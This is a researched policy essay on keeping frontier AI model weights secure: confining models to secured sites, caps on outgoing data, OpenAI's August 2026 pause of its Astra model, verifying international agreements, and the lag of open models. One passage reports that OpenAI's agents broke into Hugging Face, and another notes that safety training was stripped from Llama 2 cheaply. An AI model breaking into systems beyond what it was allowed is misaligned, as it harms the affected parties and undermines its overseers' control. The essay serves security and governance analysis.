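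Customers would then use smaller models outside the secure zone, which the SL5 draft allows for models that pose less risk. If the developer made a smaller model inside the enclave, it would have to move the model out on an encrypted drive, because a 100-gigabyte file would take 37 days to send under the one-year limit. The developer could instead send out the strong model's answers and use them to train a smaller model elsewhere. Sending a billion tokens of answers would take about 19 hours if nothing else used the connection. But a thief who obtained the answers could also train a model on them.

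Customers might still get some benefit from the strong model. Rinberg and colleagues propose a layered design based on their yes-or-no method, in which a smaller gateway model writes the answers. At ten bits per problem, the one-year limit would allow about 25,000 problems a second, compared with 15 full answers of 1,000 tokens each. This eases the bandwidth limit, but the strong model still has to work on every problem, so the available hardware would still limit how many it could handle.

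Present evidence suggests the benefit to customers would be modest, since asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small and inconsistent improvements. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on maths, science and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong, but not on advice or creative writing. The design also assumes that the gateway model would be much less dangerous if stolen than the other model. If theft of either would be extremely dangerous, both need a tight limit, and the layers may achieve nothing.

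A developer could also restrict the strongest model to a few customers. OpenAI has done this with the advanced cybersecurity abilities of Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with full access include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI did this to prevent misuse, but a developer with only a few hundred secured instances could do the same to reserve them for the customers who most need them.

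Finally, a developer could withdraw the model from places that are hard to secure. These differ in how much capacity they hold:

- Partner clouds probably hold the most, since leading developers rent so much of their hardware. Leaving them could bring a developer down to a tenth of its capacity, as in the earlier example, until its partners built compliant halls.
- Foreign regions matter for speed. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that inference often runs close to users because they want quick responses. If serving a distant country from home added 0.15 seconds to each request, someone chatting would barely notice, but an agent that made 200 requests in a row would take 30 seconds longer.
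- Customers' own premises hold little hardware but add many sites. Fifty customers with one eight-accelerator instance each would use less than 0.3 percent of the 144,000 accelerators. The developer would have to guard fifty more buildings, so these copies would probably be the first to go.

Withdrawing a model from some sites doesn't have to reduce the number of users if the remaining sites can take over the work. A customer abroad can send requests to an American data centre, which even the Diffusion Rule allowed. But some customers can't send their data abroad or off their premises, so they would lose access and have to make do with an older or open model.

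### What happened when OpenAI paused Astra

OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August 2026, when it stopped work that did not meet new security requirements. In July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it had immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

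On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and better protection and encryption for the weights. It paused internal Astra activities that did not yet comply with them.

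On 18 August OpenAI reported that it had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to compliant environments and was moving safety and alignment work first. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold.

That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, 25 days after announcing the Astra pause, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It hasn't said when all the paused work had resumed. Fortune reported that Astra's release had slipped by a few weeks.

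The causes of the slowdown are hard to separate. OpenAI's framework already committed it to pausing at the Critical level. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though its own account gives both the break-in and Astra as reasons for slowing down. Some of the lost time went into testing the models' behaviour rather than security.

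The episode is good evidence that a developer will stop valuable work when its environment doesn't meet a security requirement, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had required substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The episode also suggests that a developer with enough compliant accelerators might still run fewer instances for a while, because engineers have to adapt each workload to its new environment.

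OpenAI's pause is much weaker evidence about either ceiling. OpenAI improved the isolation and monitoring of its research systems, mainly to contain its own models. Changes like these take weeks, whereas a shielded data centre takes years. OpenAI did not announce an SL5 building, a dedicated-server rule or a fixed cap on outgoing data. Astra had no public users at the time, so the pause doesn't show what would happen to customers if a model they already relied on had to move. OpenAI also chose its own requirements and decided when it had met them, which a company under a legal mandate could not do. It has not published how many accelerators or instances the pause affected, so outsiders can't calculate how much capacity it lost.

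## Whether fewer instances are worth the protection

The simplest argument for confining a frontier model to a few sites is that a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the weakest site determines how safe they are.

Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, used the F-35 fighter as an example in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Many companies worked on the plane, and Chinese attackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used that access to reach others. The US government had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone and badly wanted to protect it, but still lost many of the designs.

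Confinement also makes each site a more attractive target. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centres that train frontier models, and expects capable states to target them. Spreading copies across more sites would protect against the destruction of one site but would not reduce the risk of theft, because every copy is complete. A developer with only one or two sites would therefore want an encrypted backup elsewhere and would have to guard the key separately.

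### Accounting for every copy

Confinement could also help governments check how a model is used. Suppose two countries agree to run a powerful model only with filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Inspectors can check the filters on every instance they know about, but a country that wanted to cheat would use one they didn't know about, so checking 99 percent of the instances gives little assurance about the rest. A hidden copy of the hypothetical one-terabyte model could serve 100 unfiltered streams from eight accelerators, and its owner could duplicate it on any other hardware available.

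*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Thiergart wrote with Aaron Scher, sets two conditions for verifying how a model is used. Inspectors must know about every running copy, and every known copy must have the agreed oversight. Confinement helps with the first condition, because inspectors can watch the boundaries of a few data centres instead of searching for copies everywhere. A hardware cap on outgoing data would help them confirm that no full copy had left over the network. But they would have to start watching when training began, since someone could otherwise copy the model before they arrived.

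Scher and Thiergart call confinement the most promising approach. The table summarizes their options, with time estimates from November 2024.

| Way to account for the copies | Estimated time to develop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights in the data centre that trained them, or a few others | 1–5 years | The country running the site might itself take a copy out |
| Restrict nearly all of the world's AI chips to approved models | 2–6 years | Probably infeasible if the model can run on consumer hardware |
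| Encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them | No estimate | Those chips may not be secure enough |
| Run a small but essential part of the model at a monitored central site | No estimate (speculative) | Others must find that part very hard to reproduce |

Confining data is harder when the goal is verification rather than preventing theft, because the site's owner may be the one smuggling it out, as in MIRI's study of leaks. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might have to work together on a site's security. But foreign inspectors who get close enough to check the systems could also spy on them, so making a site easier to verify may weaken its security. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from military bases and other computing, so that inspectors see as little else as possible.

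*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring how chips are used instead of protecting the weights. Governments would check that every declared use of large-scale computing followed the rules, and that nobody was hiding other uses in known or secret data centres. The evidence would come from six largely independent sources: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between them, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in such a system, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

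Their proposal covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, which suits training frontier models but could miss a smaller deployment. A hidden cluster of 1,000 accelerators could hold 125 instances of the hypothetical model and serve 12,500 streams. Confinement would keep the weights from reaching such a cluster. An agreement that only restricts training could probably do without confinement, but an agreement on how people use a particular model would need it or something equally difficult.

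### Who would still have access

One objection is that strict hosting would let only developers and governments use the strongest models. RAND's secure inference site, for example, is not designed for ordinary customers. If a rule also limited the number of instances, a developer would have to ration access or raise its prices. Customers who lost access would turn to weaker models, and the extra demand could make those models more expensive too.

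Concentration could be a problem for governments as well. CNAS (2026), a US national security think tank, warns that a move towards monopoly might weaken the government's power to protect national security if one AI provider became too big to fail. Expensive building requirements could push the market that way, because few companies could afford them. But CNAS points out that a decentralised market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

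Where the weights are stored and who may use the model are separate decisions. Confining the weights to secured servers forces a developer to restrict access only if there is too little secured hardware, the servers are air-gapped, or the cap on outgoing data is very low. The objection is therefore much stronger against SL5 than against a dedicated-server rule, provided that enough machines meet that rule.

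One way to limit the harm is to apply strict rules only to the most capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes requirements for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, starting at 10²⁶ operations. Security rules would tighten as models became more capable. Only a few companies would have to comply, because few can afford to train models of that size. Governments could refuse advanced chips to companies that didn't comply. Belfield also proposes an international agency to check safeguards and share the benefits of AI, so countries without a frontier developer would gain something too.

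The threshold is hard to choose. Belfield expects it to rise over time so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about an eighth as many two years later. A rising threshold would protect the leading developers' newest models, but it would stop covering a dangerous ability once that ability took little computation to reproduce. Containing the ability would require a falling threshold that covered more and more companies.

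### The pressure to build abroad

Countries without a compliant site could use a confined model only over the internet, and would depend on a foreign company and its government to keep the connection open.

American developers also have reasons to want sites abroad, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Getting a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, although the country is still among the fastest at supplying power. Some counties have stopped approving new data centres, and several states are considering statewide bans. Other governments offer plentiful energy, subsidies and faster permits, and Gulf investors can supply capital. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

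US export policy pushes in the same direction. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan promotes exporting hardware, models and software together to countries that join an American AI alliance. If an exported model runs in a partner country, its weights are there too.

Brookings identifies several risks that a well-built site would not remove. Local law might force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. A host government could gain leverage over the United States, because moving a data centre is expensive. The site might also be within range of an enemy. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, water from the fire suppression systems added to the damage. Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. Its project has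 funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments allow data centres. But Brookings considers which kinds of work could go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than arguing for or against foreign sites in general.

Commercial and security needs suggest different answers to that question. Inference benefits from being close to users, whereas a developer can train a model almost anywhere, so it has good reason to seek cheap power. But a training site holds the newest weights and much of the research behind them, so it is one of the worst things to put in a country that can't protect it. A developer could send less capable models abroad to serve local users and keep the strongest at home, as a graded rule would allow. The government would then have to ensure there was enough power at home.

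### If open models are only four months behind

Another objection is that protecting weights achieves little if anyone can soon download a model that is nearly as good. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of overall capability was 8 points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

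Epoch AI had previously put the average lag at three months. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* concludes from a comparison with private benchmarks that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside companies hosting the open models may degrade them, which would make the gap look larger in private tests. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers the recent open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

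The lag also doesn't measure how much better a stolen model would be. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). A thief who took the best closed model would have immediately gained nine points over GLM-5.2. These comparisons also leave out stronger models that developers keep for internal use, which may be the ones most worth stealing.

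Four months can matter a great deal if a model is good at finding unknown flaws in software, because defenders can use the time to fix them. Sytsma (2026) makes the same case more generally in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, arguing that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall and more people have a reason to acquire it. Export controls and similar measures can delay the spread of the capability but probably can't prevent it, so Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences and control the other things an attacker would need to cause harm.

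The thief would also get a working model without doing the research. On the earlier assumptions, a state with 2,400 accelerators could run 30,000 agents on the stolen weights, as many as Anthropic counted on its main internal platform. Safety training would not stop the thief. Ladish says his group removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open model, for a few hundred dollars. He also argues that someone willing to steal a model under competitive pressure is less likely than its developer to use it carefully.

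The short lag is a better argument against very long protection than against protection in general. If a stolen model stays ahead of the open ones for only four months, the developer could set its outbound cap so that theft takes at least four months instead of a year. The cap could then be three times as high and allow about 900 full-text streams instead of 300. If the lag is eight months, the cap would allow about 450. These figures assume that the thief has to take the full file and that open models keep catching up at the same rate. The second assumption depends on companies continuing to publish their best models, which they could stop doing at any time.

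### Ideas and outputs

A rival might also catch up by stealing research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied this problem with 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain "algorithmic insights", their term for techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Most of these attacks also threaten weights, but ideas are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to use, while a stolen idea can improve every model he trains afterwards, but only if he has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A state with a large AI industry might therefore gain more from the idea, and a group that can't train its own models would gain more from the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how much ideas can matter. Its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks,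 although training them reportedly took about a tenth of the computation, partly because of better algorithms. The example doesn't show that DeepSeek stole any ideas.

Protecting ideas against states would disrupt work even more than protecting weights. At the highest of the report's five levels, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, researchers could not work on protected ideas from home, and some staff might live on site. The experts generally agreed that strict measures would be costly but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Some experts with a conventional cybersecurity background doubted that shielded rooms were needed, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential.

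A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and the second level for ideas, which a company might choose if it thought its weights were the more likely target. Securing the weights would still help protect some of the ideas, because a thief can learn about a model's design from its weights. A rival who steals only an idea also has to pay to train a model, and export controls on chips can make training harder.

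Weight security does much less to stop a rival from training on a model's answers (distillation). Even the one-year cap from the earlier example would allow about 470 billion tokens of output a year. A rival posing as a customer would get only part of that, and the developer could ban suspicious accounts. But the developer couldn't stop all such copying without also refusing legitimate customers.

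### When to start

Early security requirements could slow down the developers most willing to follow them. Ladish guessed, without a detailed estimate, that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. His main worry, which doesn't depend on that figure, was that the company would be at a competitive disadvantage. Nevo describes the same problem. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a new economic model in which competition can lead firms racing towards advanced AI to put speed ahead of safety.

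Someone who opposes an early national mandate because foreign rivals would escape it assumes that the safer developers have only a small lead, which a delay of a few months could erase. They may also assume that the most dangerous models are still some years away, in which case companies could wait for better chips and a tested standard. A rule written too early might require the wrong design, as the Diffusion Rule arguably did when it made no exception for confidential computing.

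People who want to start early worry more about measures that companies can't add at the last minute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some measures against the most capable states could take years to prepare. Scher and Thiergart also say that securing weights against theft needs early investment.

The disagreement depends largely on how fast capabilities grow. Suppose a secure site takes three years to prepare. A developer can wait two years before ordering it if the first model that needs it is five years away, but if that model is 18 months away, a site ordered today will be 18 months late. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training computation for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms add a gain of about threefold. Together these make a factor of about 15 a year, or more than 3,000 over three years. Nobody knows how much more dangerous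 that increase would make a model, and shortages of power or money could slow the trend. But anyone who expects the trend to continue has a strong reason to order the building before knowing which model will need it.

A government mandate could also follow Nevo's distinction between preparing security and using it, by requiring secure construction now and the strict operating rules only once a model crossed a threshold. On the earlier illustrative figures, the construction would add about $530 million over three years at a gigawatt site. If capabilities grew slowly, the developer would have spent that money before it needed the protection. But if no secure site was ready when capabilities grew quickly, the developer would have to stop using its best model or run it where a state might steal it.
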